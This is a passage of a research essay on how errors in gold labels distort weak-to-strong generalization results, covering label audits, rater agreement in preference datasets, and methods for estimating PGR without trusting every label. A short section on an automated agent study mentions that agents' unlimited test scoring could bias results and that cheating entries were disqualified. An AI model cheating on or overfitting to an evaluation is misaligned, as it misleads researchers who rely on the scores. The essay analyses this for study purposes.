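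The reviewing is the weakest part of the audit. One member of the research team judged all the items without seeing the labels or the models' answers. The protocol called for a second person, but the team used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, instead. An author then decided the cases where the two reviews differed, after seeing the overall results but not which model had given which answer. The two reviews differed on only three HaluEval items but on 21 of 50 items from RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot replies, so the RewardBench corrections are much less certain.

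Correcting the labels also widened GPT-6's lead on the two other benchmarks in the audit, from 1.3 points to 3.0 on RewardBench and from 14.6 to 16.0 on JudgeBench, which has harder questions about correctness. As on FOLIO, the label errors had made the stronger model's lead look too small.

### A task where the truth comes from elsewhere

All of these audits replace one set of human judgments with another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) avoids this with a task in which a model is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the one by the man. The bloggers stated their own gender, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the posts.

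Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs. A large language model reached 80% after training on labels it generated itself. The method searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the true labels, and much better than giving the model examples labeled by the annotators.

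If the annotators' answers had been the gold labels, and the model's mistakes were independent of theirs, the model would have matched them on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the pairs. Its score would have been close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it was right on 80% of the pairs. Most datasets have far more accurate labels, but a 40% error rate may be realistic for the tasks that weak-to-strong research is ultimately about, which people can't judge well.

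### High scores on flawed labels

Flawed labels can also lead to the opposite mistake, where researchers take a high score as evidence of superhuman skill. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues examined the claim that language models had overtaken people at understanding text. On SuperGLUE, the best systems beat the human scores on six of ten tasks, including MultiRC, where the margin was 7.8 points.

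They found that the comparison favored the systems in several ways. On most tasks, people answered only a sample of the items, while the systems answered all of them. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and low pay may have led to careless work. Most importantly for label errors, the systems had trained on labels from the same source as the test labels, so they could learn accidental patterns that the human participants had little chance to learn.

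On BoolQ, a perfect reader can score only slightly higher than a good human reader. The dataset makers' own check suggests that 4.5% of the labels are wrong and another 5.5% are debatable. If so, a perfect reader would score between 90% and 95.5%, depending on how it answered the debatable questions. The human score was 89%, and the five best systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4%. A system at 92.4% might be an excellent reader that lost points to bad labels, or a mediocre one that gained points by learning to reproduce them.

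ChatGPT, which had not trained on these tasks, scored 86.8% on BoolQ and 64.6% on WiC, below the human scores on both. One would expect this if the specialized systems owed part of their lead to training on the labels, but the early 2023 version of ChatGPT may also have been worse at the tasks themselves.

Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence of superhuman performance, but they couldn't show that people were still better either. The systems they studied are long out of date, and GPT-6's results on HaluEval are better evidence of a model being more accurate than its labels than any SuperGLUE score was. The HaluEval evidence came from people who checked the disputed answers one by one. GPT-6 scored lower than JEV on the original labels.

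## When the gold label is a human preference

In reward modeling, a gold label records which of two answers a person preferred. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then use it in place of human raters when training a chatbot. Burns and colleagues ran one of their weak-to-strong experiments on ChatGPT preference data, and students recovered far less of the performance gap than on the language datasets.

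Each item in that data is a conversation with two possible replies and a label showing which one the rater chose. The model gives each reply a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that a rater would choose the second. For example, if the second reply scores 1 higher than the first, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Measured accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the rater's choice gets the higher score.

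### What makes a preference label wrong

A preference depends on who is labeling, unlike the answer to a science question. A label meant to record one person's preference is wrong only if that person misread a reply, clicked the wrong button or would choose differently on a second look.

If a gold label is meant to record what most people prefer, even a careful and honest rater can produce a label error. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. A randomly chosen rater will wrongly label B as the preferred reply 40% of the time, and a model that always predicts the majority's choice will match only 60% of the labels on such comparisons.

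Developers may also want the label to identify the better reply, regardless of which one raters prefer. A rater who chooses a fluent reply with an invented citation has then mislabeled the pair, even if most people would make the same choice. A student that learns to favor such replies is right only if the standard is what most people prefer, but its measured accuracy is the same under either standard.

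### How often raters agree

Two datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA show how much agreement depends on filtering. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which at least three people rated the helpfulness of each reply from 0 to 4. Their agreement was initially 0.465 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements most.

The team then clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters, and added two more raters when the first three strongly disagreed. It kept the three ratings that agreed most, which helped raise kappa to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed by more than two points raised kappa to 0.791. In total, the team and its contractor discarded about half of the ratings.

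The second dataset has 40,476 direct comparisons of two replies, rated on a six-point scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Here too, they calculated kappa after removing outliers and samples with large disagreements.

Keeping the ratings that agree most creates some of this agreement. With only two possible answers, any five raters include at least three who agree, so keeping those three would give perfect agreement even if all five had answered at random. The effect is weaker on a longer scale, and many samples had only three raters, but a kappa of 0.890 still overstates how often a new rater would agree. The initial 0.465 may understate it, because the guidelines were less clear then.

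Raters also express stronger or weaker preferences depending on which contractor manages them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one contractor's ratings cluster around "better", while the other's cluster around a tie. The NVIDIA team suggests that the first contractor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the second contractor's prompts were easier. The team leaves out ties when it trains reward models, which removes many of the comparisons with the most arbitrary labels.

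### Length, style and fluent mistakes

A preference for long replies is the easiest bias to measure. The correlation between a reply's length and its helpfulness rating was 0.195 in the original HelpSteer dataset and 0.085 in HelpSteer2, where length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Rated correctness has a correlation of 0.943 with helpfulness. This is weak evidence that highly rated replies are accurate, because the same people gave both ratings, and a rater who misses an invented fact will probably give the reply high marks on both.

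Some raters missed mistakes in replies they scored highly. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for bad replies among the 8,433 in HelpSteer2 with the top helpfulness rating. They flagged a reply as suspicious if showing it to a language model as an example made the model worse at predicting other top-rated replies to similar prompts. They then paired the flagged replies with similar ones that raters had scored low, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether both had the same flaw. Gemini found a shared flaw in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 pairs that the method hadn't flagged. The flaws included invented citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions. Song and colleagues suggest that raters favor fluent, well-formatted replies even when they contain false information.

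They also audited HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Gemini judged 18.4% of randomly chosen labels to be wrong. But AI judges from different model families agreed with each other on only 60% to 68% of the pairs, so that estimate is very rough.

Preference-trained models rejected the human label on 73% to 83% of the errors that Gemini confirmed in the HH-RLHF test set. This is encouraging, but an AI model selected these errors, so they leave out mistakes that AI models share with human raters.

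Reward models can also have strong style biases. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote correct and incorrect replies in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When the incorrect reply had the more elaborate style, even leading reward models scored the correct one higher only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. In one example, a short, correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. A version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

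These models may have learned the bias from human preferences, but the test doesn't show that. Many preference datasets include labels from language models, which could be the source instead. Longer replies are also often better, so a model could learn to rely on length even from accurate labels.

### Can label errors explain a PGR of 10%?

On the ChatGPT data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, and almost never more than 20%. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question.

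Random label errors are not enough, because they leave PGR unchanged on average. Systematic errors could lower it if the student matched wrong labels less often than the supervisor and the ceiling do. Suppose that the true PGR is 0.5, the measured PGR is 0.1 and the measured gap is 10 points. The formula for yes/no tasks given earlier shows how far the student's match rate would have to fall below the weighted average of the other two models' rates:

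| Wrong labels | Required difference in match rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40 percentage points |
| 10% | 20 percentage points |
| 20% | 10 percentage points |

A 40-point difference would be extreme, but a 10-point difference would not. If the ChatGPT labels contain as many errors as Gemini found in HH-RLHF, systematic errors could produce the whole effect. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't check its labels.

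Much of the original shortfall in PGR probably came from how the student trained, since changes to training raised PGR while the gold labels stayed the same. Burns and colleagues first finetuned the large model to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the step that scored best on the gold labels, PGR reached 30% to 40%. Using the test labels to choose when to stop could favor students that match wrong labels, but stopping this way added only about 5 points by itself.

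Part of the remaining shortfall could come from preferences that a model can't infer from its pretraining. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues built an extreme case in which the preferred poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model trained on its own labels did no better than chance, because nothing about poetry in general implies that preference. HelpSteer3-Preference also has rules of this kind, though they are less arbitrary. For example, under its guidelines, raters consider whether code has enough comments.

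A ceiling model can learn such rules from thousands of gold labels, but the student has to learn them from a weak supervisor that may have learned them poorly. PGR would then be low even if every label followed the guidelines. This explanation is consistent with the benefit of the extra finetuning, which Burns and colleagues intended to make the task more familiar to the model, but they didn't test it against the possibility of label errors.

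### Anthropic's automated study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study that Anthropic released in April 2026, reported much higher PGRs on preference data. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model. (Jiaxin Wen is also the first author of the study with the poems.) The chat data for training came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test data included held-out items from the same datasets, as well as items from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 to test whether the students could handle a different kind of data.

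Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days (800 hours in total) and reached 0.97. They could run experiments, share findings and request a PGR score as often as they liked. The work cost about $18,000.

The researchers then applied the agents' best method to math and coding tasks, allowing changes only to its settings. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second method they transferred reached 0.75 on math but made students worse than their supervisor on coding.

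A trial on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong model, gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the research post identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The tested method uses the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's own judgment to estimate how likely each weak label is to be right, then trains the student on the corrected labels. It failed on the production data because the strong model's initial judgments were too weak to correct much.

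### How the four chat datasets got their labels

The two HelpSteer datasets contain people's judgments of quality. The other two are closer to exams with right and wrong answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) chose to measure accuracy in *RewardBench 2* because preferences are subjective. Most of its questions have one right reply and three wrong ones.

| Dataset | How replies got their labels | Checks by the makers | Later audit |
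|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People rated each reply | Three to five raters, heavy filtering | Song and colleagues found top-rated replies with serious flaws |
| HelpSteer3 | People compared two replies, some with specialist knowledge | Three to five raters, heavy filtering | None found |
| RM-Bench | GPT-4o wrote most replies, some with deliberate errors | People checked chat facts; tests and answer keys checked code and math | Land and Bikel found wrong and ambiguous labels |
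| RewardBench 2 | Different rules for each of six subjects | AI judges, software checks, majority votes and manual review | Land and Bikel found wrong labels |

The checks in RewardBench 2 vary widely by section. For factual questions, two language models had to agree that a reply was accurate or inaccurate, and people checked only some of the results. Researchers checked every math item by hand. In the section that tests whether replies stay on topic, a language model rewrote prompts so that replies to the new versions would miss the original question, and researchers verified the procedure but not each item.

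Labels built from rules have their own errors. Land and Bikel describe an RM-Bench item that asks for an angle of a triangle. Both replies give the correct answer, 37°, but the gold label favors a short paragraph over numbered steps. They also found that when RM-Bench pairs a short, correct reply with a detailed but flawed one, the flaw can matter less than the short reply's lack of detail.

The ceiling model in Anthropic's study learned from HelpSteer ratings, but RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 mostly test correctness. If the ceiling model learned that raters like fluent replies, this would help it on the HelpSteer test items and could hurt it on the other two datasets. A student that learned less of this preference might then come close to the ceiling model, or beat it, on those two. The overall PGR of 0.97 combines all three datasets, so it doesn't show on which ones the student came close.

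### Selecting for label errors

An agent that keeps whichever method has the highest measured PGR will favor students that match the gold labels, including the wrong ones. On any test set, measured accuracy is

(1 − *e*)*a* + *ep*

where *e* and *p* are again the share of wrong labels and the student's match rate on them, and *a* is its accuracy on correctly labeled items. A search for the highest score rewards both *a* and *p*.

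How much of the gain comes from wrong labels depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose 18% of the labels are wrong, and *p* varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Early in a search, *a* might have the same standard deviation. If *a* and *p* are independent and normally distributed, only about 5% of the expected gain in measured accuracy comes from matching wrong labels. Later, when the candidates are all good and the standard deviation of *a* is just 1 point, the share rises to about 55%. On a yes/no task, the selected student's true accuracy would then be slightly lower than the average candidate's, because every wrong label it matches is a wrong answer.

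Selection also affects the student more than the ceiling. In Anthropic's study, the agents searched for better students while the ceiling stayed fixed, so any increase in how often a student's answers matched wrong labels would raise PGR.

Land and Bikel found one reward model that this kind of selection may have produced. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the wrong labels they detected in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. It also ranks first among the models Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2, with 84.1% against 82.1% for the runner-up. If 5% of the labels were wrong, matching 78% of them instead of 38% would add two points to its score, equal to its entire lead. Land and Bikel can't tell whether its developers selected it for benchmark scores or its training data included the test items. The other reward models showed no such tendency to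 match wrong labels, so a model can score well without it.

Wen and colleagues don't report how often their students matched wrong labels, or any check of the labels. They acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between models. Anthropic disqualified entries in which it detected cheating, but selecting models by their test scores can bias the results even when nobody cheats.

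Matching label errors is still unlikely to account for most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. With a 20-point gap, that rise is about 15 points of accuracy. If 10% of the labels were wrong and true accuracy didn't change, the student's rate of matching those wrong labels would have to rise by 74 percentage points. The PGR of 0.94 on math, where answers don't depend on raters' taste, is also evidence of a real improvement. Small differences between the agents' best methods are much less certain. In the audit by Li and colleagues, correcting the labels reversed the order of two AI judges, which shows how easily such a ranking can change.

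### Training without human labels

If human preferences are unreliable, a strong model might do better without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests this by having a model search for its own training labels, as in the poem and blog-post experiments.

One task used pairs of replies from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for chatbots. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 2,048 comparisons and tested it on 933 others:

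| Source of training labels | Accuracy on the test labels |
|---|---|
| One person per comparison | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| The model's own search | 68.0% |

The test labels are majority votes of four people, so they should be more reliable than the training labels, which each come from one person. They may still contain many errors. If each person is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, and a coin flip decides ties, the majority is right on 84% of comparisons, the same as with three people.

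The 2.5-point lead over human labels amounts to about 23 comparisons. If the two models gave different answers on a fifth of the test items, the standard error of the lead would be about 1.5 points. The published margins of 0.6 and 0.7 points include variation between three training runs but not variation from the choice of test items, so they make the lead look more certain than it is.

Shared human habits would probably favor the model trained on human labels, because people also provided the test labels. Its lower score is therefore somewhat stronger evidence for the unsupervised method than the 2.5-point gap alone. But the test can't show whether the unsupervised model judges replies better than people do, because any disagreement with the majority of four counts as an error.

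On two other tasks, the unsupervised method came close to training on gold labels. It scored 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 77.0% against 78.1% on checking solutions to GSM8K problems. The GSM8K gold labels partly depend on a language model too, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the intermediate steps.

Finally, the researchers trained two chatbots based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a reward model trained on unsupervised labels, and the other from a reward model trained on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the two chatbots about the same average score. The first scored higher on chat and safety, and the second scored higher on math and coding. People might not rate the two equally, especially if the Opus reward model learned the same biases as the human labels.

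## Ways to score without trusting every gold label

Researchers don't need a perfect test set to estimate PGR, because a wrong label affects it only where the three models give different answers.

### Re-checking disagreements

If the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all give the same answer to an item, they are all right or all wrong, so the item adds the same amount to each score and cancels when PGR subtracts one score from another. People therefore need to check only the items on which the three disagree.

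Suppose a test set has 2,000 yes/no items and the three models agree on 1,400 of them. On each of the other 600, one model disagrees with the other two. People relabel these 600 items and overturn 45 of the gold labels.

| Model that differs from the other two | Items | Right by the gold labels | Right by the checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 400 | 80 | 70 |
| Student | 120 | 30 | 50 |
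| Ceiling | 80 | 60 | 45 |

By the gold labels, the supervisor is right on 80 of the 400 items in the first row and wrong on 320, so the student and the ceiling each lead it by 240 items. The student loses 60 of that lead in the second row, where it is right on 30 items and wrong on 90, and ends 180 ahead. The ceiling gains 40 in the third row and ends 280 ahead. PGR is therefore 180/280, or 0.64. By the checked labels, the student leads by 240 and the ceiling by 270, so PGR is 0.89.

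Some of the 1,400 unchecked labels may be wrong, but those errors shift all three accuracies equally. The procedure therefore gives the right PGR but not the right accuracies. A team that wants both can also check a random sample of the 1,400 and scale up the result. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of sampling on GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 in proportion to the size of each group. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when they drew equal numbers from each group.

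Some of the 600 checks matter much more than others. A changed label in the first row changes both leads by the same amount, which barely affects PGR when PGR is close to 1. If the team had checked only the 200 items in the other two rows, the leads would have been 220 and 250, for a PGR of 0.88.

The checkers must not know which model gave which answer, because they might trust the ceiling on close calls as the strongest model. If that changed their verdict on 20 of the 80 items in the third row, the ceiling's lead would grow from 270 to 310 and PGR would fall from 0.89 to 0.77. On a yes/no task, the checkers don't need to see any model's answer or the gold label. Mixing in items on which the models agreed keeps the checkers from assuming that every item is a trick question.

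Researchers usually keep the same supervisor and ceiling while they try new ways of training the student. For each new student, people then need to make new checks only on items where it contradicts both (120 items in the example). But an automated search that scores hundreds of students could still require people to check much of the test set.

This procedure checks an item whenever the three models give different answers, whatever its gold label, so it avoids the selection bias of audits that check only the labels that differ from a model's answer. But it assumes that the checkers are right. If they misread a phrase the same way the original annotators did, they will confirm the wrong labels. It also doesn't correct mistakes that the ceiling learned from its training labels. With more than two classes, items on which all three models give the same answer still cancel, but on the rest all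 three may be wrong, so the checkers have to consider every class.

### Cleaned test sets

Another option is to use a test set that someone has already cleaned. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, made "platinum" versions of 15 older datasets. They gave each question to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong recorded answers and deleted badly written questions.

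To clean the 14 text datasets, the team deleted 310 of their 3,062 questions and corrected 26. It deleted about a quarter of the questions in the three reading datasets, often because a question had too many acceptable answers to list. One faulty question from the math dataset GSM8K starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

Models often matched the recorded answers to these flawed questions. In GSM8K, the team deleted 26 of 300 questions and corrected one. This lowered the average model's errors from 10.1 to 5.2, so the average model must have matched the original answer on about four-fifths of the 27. In many of these cases, models could probably guess the intended answer. A large student may be better than a small supervisor at working out what a careless writer meant, and the cleaned set no longer tests that ability, which is a loss only if the researchers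 want to measure it.

A flawed question stays in the set if every model gave the recorded answer, so even a perfect student could lose points. The checkers can also make mistakes. Gema and colleagues had also reviewed 100 of the math questions, and the two teams disagreed on only one, where one of Gema's experts had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

None of the 15 datasets is among the 22 in the original weak-to-strong experiments, though Shi and colleagues later used one of the 15, GSM8K. The cleaned sets are also small. In the earlier example with 2,000 test items, the standard error in PGR was 0.04 to 0.05. With the 274 questions left in the cleaned GSM8K sample, the standard error would be about 0.12, which could easily be larger than the bias that cleaning removed.

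### Correcting for known error rates

A researcher who knows how often graders make mistakes can correct a model's score without finding the individual errors. Choi and colleagues adapt a formula from medical screening, where it estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Let *θ* be a model's true accuracy, *s* the chance that a grader accepts a right answer, and *α* the chance that a grader accepts a wrong one. The share of answers that graders accept is

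*r* = *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

*θ* = (*r* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*)

Suppose graders accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| | Accepted by graders | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 73.75% | 75% |
| Strong student | 84.8% | 88% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.5% | 90% |
| PGR | 0.867 | 0.867 |

The correction changes every accuracy but leaves PGR the same. Subtracting one corrected accuracy from another cancels the *α* in the numerator, and dividing one gap by the other to get PGR cancels their shared denominator, *s* − *α*.

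This is true only if *s* and *α* are the same for all three models. Comparing answers with gold labels is also a kind of grading, and its error rates differ between models if some have learned more of the annotators' mistakes than others. In an earlier example, 6% of the gold labels were wrong, and the supervisor, student and ceiling matched 50%, 40% and 70% of those wrong labels. Scoring against the gold labels therefore marks 12% of the supervisor's wrong answers as correct, 20% of the student's and 42% of the ceiling's. Correcting all three scores with one pair of rates would leave PGR at 0.68, when its true value is 0.87.

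Estimating separate rates for each model would fix this, but people would have to check a sample of each model's right and wrong answers. Re-checking the disagreements is simpler.

The correction also increases the accuracies' standard errors, by about 18% with the rates above. A larger test set doesn't reduce any uncertainty about the rates. If the rates are unknown and each answer has only one human label, the true accuracy can't be determined without further assumptions. Choi and colleagues derived these results but did not test them with fallible graders. Their experiments treated the benchmarks' answer keys as correct.

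They also tested AI models as graders, using the same formula. An AI grader still needs human labels to estimate its error rates, and in only 6 of 56 pairings of a grader with a graded model did this take fewer labels than having people check the answers directly. On a second benchmark, with images, no pairing reduced the number of labels needed. The most efficient pairing was GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy but would have needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. A grader that accepts almost everything has high accuracy when the graded model is usually right, but its grades are little help in estimating how often that model is wrong.

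### Bounds from disagreement between annotators

When several people label the same items, their disagreements limit how accurate the average annotator can be, even if nobody knows the right answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this limit to test whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator.

If two annotators are each right 90% of the time, independently, both are right on 81% of the items, so they must agree at least that often. The same reasoning in reverse gives an upper bound:

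average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

The average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the bound loose when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues also calculate a tighter, approximate bound that leaves out this self-agreement.

The upper bound assumes that an annotator is at least as likely to be right on items that another annotator gets right as on other items. This is usually plausible because some items are easier than others, but it could fail for specialists who each know a different part of the subject. Shared mistakes increase agreement, so they make the bound overestimate the annotators' accuracy by more, but it is still a valid upper bound.

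A second bound applies to the model:

model accuracy ≥ agreement with the annotators' combined label

This method assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. On a yes/no task, this means the model matches wrong combined labels less than half the time. If the lower bound on the model's accuracy is above the upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

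Xu and colleagues applied the bounds to natural language inference (SNLI) and movie-review sentiment (SST), including the SST-2 version used in weak-to-strong experiments.

| Task | Upper bound for annotators | Approximate upper bound | Best model's lower bound | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two classes) | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| SST-5 (five classes) | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | None |
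| SNLI (three classes) | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | Over 99.9% |

The confidence figures account for the size of each test set (1,821 items for SST-2 and 10,000 for SNLI) but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

That possibility is serious here because the models trained on labels from the same sources as the test labels. Suppose 8% of SNLI's combined labels are wrong, and the best model, SemBERT, repeats the wrong label on 70% of those items and gives the true one on 20%. Its score would be four points too high, and its true accuracy would be 87.9%, no higher than the approximate bound for annotators.

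Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on 100 computer-generated images, where ten annotators picked the most common shape. Annotators were right 54.2% of the time overall and 58.6% of the time when another annotator was right. On the images where the combined label was wrong, a strong model was right 89.5% of the time. Both assumptions held in this test and in a similar one with colors. But the models had learned from labels that a program computed, so they had no human mistakes to copy. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of trusted labels to check the assumptions on real tasks.

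In a weak-to-strong experiment, the second assumption is more plausible for the student than for the ceiling model, which was trained on gold labels. The bounds still can't determine PGR, because lower bounds on two accuracies don't determine the difference between them. They also can't show that a student is more accurate than the gold labels, because they compare the student with the average individual annotator, and gold labels set by majority vote are usually more accurate than that annotator.

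### Chess puzzles and other checkable answers

Burns and colleagues ran a chess experiment that doesn't depend on human labels. They gave each model the moves leading up to a position and scored its next move against the first move of the recorded solution. The puzzles came from the chess website Lichess, through a dataset introduced in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021).

Lichess created the puzzles by running Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, on 200 million games between its users. Each label is the engine's choice of the one best next move (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021, *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*). People's attempts at a puzzle affect only its difficulty rating. Users can also vote on puzzles, but in *New Puzzles are here!* Lichess asks them whether they enjoyed a puzzle and which themes apply, not whether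 its solution is right. Burns and colleagues describe no further check of the moves.

These labels are probably much more accurate than most human ones, but they aren't proven correct. Unless the engine finds a forced checkmate, its evaluation is an estimate from a limited search, here about 40 million positions for each puzzle position. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a set of positions chosen because they are hard for engines, including one proposed by the physicist Roger Penrose. Such positions are probably rare among the Lichess puzzles, which were meant to have one clear solution. Running a newer version of Stockfish on the 5,000 test puzzles would be an easy way to check.

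The chess gold labels come from an engine, so the chess results provide some evidence about the language results. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend on errors in human gold labels. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. Human labeling errors can't explain these poor chess results either. Human play could still influence the models, because their pretraining data included games by good amateurs and stronger players, but if a student repeats a human mistake, the engine's label will count it as wrong.

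For some tasks, a program can compute the right answer exactly. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues provide mazes with only one path between start and finish, which an algorithm finds. Even then, the question can be faulty. Vendrow and colleagues found no errors in two of the three computer-generated logic datasets they checked, but deleted 9 of the 200 questions in the third.

Code and mathematics are partly checkable. Tests show whether a program works on the tested inputs, but people usually choose those inputs and may miss one on which the program fails. If they regularly miss the same kind of input, a model could learn to ignore it too. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, but not whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Translating into formal logic is error-prone, as the many errors in FOLIO and MALLS show.

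### Experts who only rule out answers

Some questions span several fields, so no single expert can answer them. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgments.

In their procedure, each answer option belongs to the field of a different expert. For each question, the researchers choose one of the experts at random and ask whether the option in that expert's field is right. A "yes" gives them the answer, and a "no" rules out one option. If a question has *K* options, a model that answers wrongly has a 1 in *K* − 1 chance of picking the one that the expert ruled out. If the model avoids the ruled-out option on a share *q* of the questions, its estimated accuracy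 is therefore

(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If each question has four options and a model avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%.

A label that rules out one option provides less information than one that gives the right answer, so the method needs more labels to reach the same precision. It needs about 3.4 times as many with four options and a model that is 85% accurate, and 71 times as many with 16 options and a model that is 20% accurate.

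Yin and colleagues tested the method by using known answers to simulate the experts. With 300 ruled-out options on a set of medical exam questions, the average estimate was 92.7%, the same as with the full answer key. On math questions, the average estimate was 48.4%, compared with 44.2% with the full key, and the standard deviation was nearly 8 points. On financial reports from 16 industries, the standard deviation was more than 16 points, which made the estimate almost useless.

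The simulated experts never made mistakes, but real experts would sometimes rule out the right answer, and the formula magnifies those errors. If 2% of the ruled-out options were right, and these errors were random, the estimate for the model with 85% accuracy would fall to about 80%.

PGR would be less affected because it is a ratio of two performance gaps between models. The formula multiplies both gaps by the same factor, which cancels, and random expert mistakes shrink both by the same proportion. Researchers could therefore calculate PGR directly from how often the supervisor, student and ceiling avoid the ruled-out options. Mistakes that some models have learned better than others would still distort it, as they do with ordinary labels.

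Some of the yes/no items in the original weak-to-strong experiments already have a suitable form because they were made from multiple-choice questions, and each pairs a question with one candidate answer. An expert could judge such an item without knowing which of the other answers is right. But this works only if each candidate answer falls clearly within some expert's field, and many open-ended tasks don't have a fixed set of answers to divide among experts.

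### When nobody can judge the answer

If neither people nor programs can check the answers, there are no gold labels for training a strong ceiling or scoring a student, so PGR can't be calculated.

Xu and colleagues' bounds are little help on such tasks. In the blog-post experiment described earlier, people identified the male author 60% of the time and a model did so 80% of the time. If annotators' mistakes were independent, two of them would agree on 52% of the pairs, which gives an upper bound of 72% for their average accuracy. The model would match a majority vote of five people on about 61% of the pairs. Because 61% is below 72%, the bounds would not show that the model was better, even though it was 20 percentage points more accurate.

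That task could be scored only because the bloggers had stated their gender. Other answers become known later, such as whether a forecast comes true. Researchers can use such tasks to study people who can't judge the answers at the time, but success on them may not carry over to questions whose answers never become known.

Consistency checks can find some errors without an answer key, but they miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives contradictory answers, at least one must be wrong, as with the contradictory labels in MultiRC.

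Comparing the student's answers with its supervisor's only loosely limits how much their accuracy can differ. If they disagree on 20% of yes/no items, exactly one of them is right on each of those items, so the student could be anywhere from 20 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor to 20 points less accurate. Their answers alone can't show where in that range the student falls.
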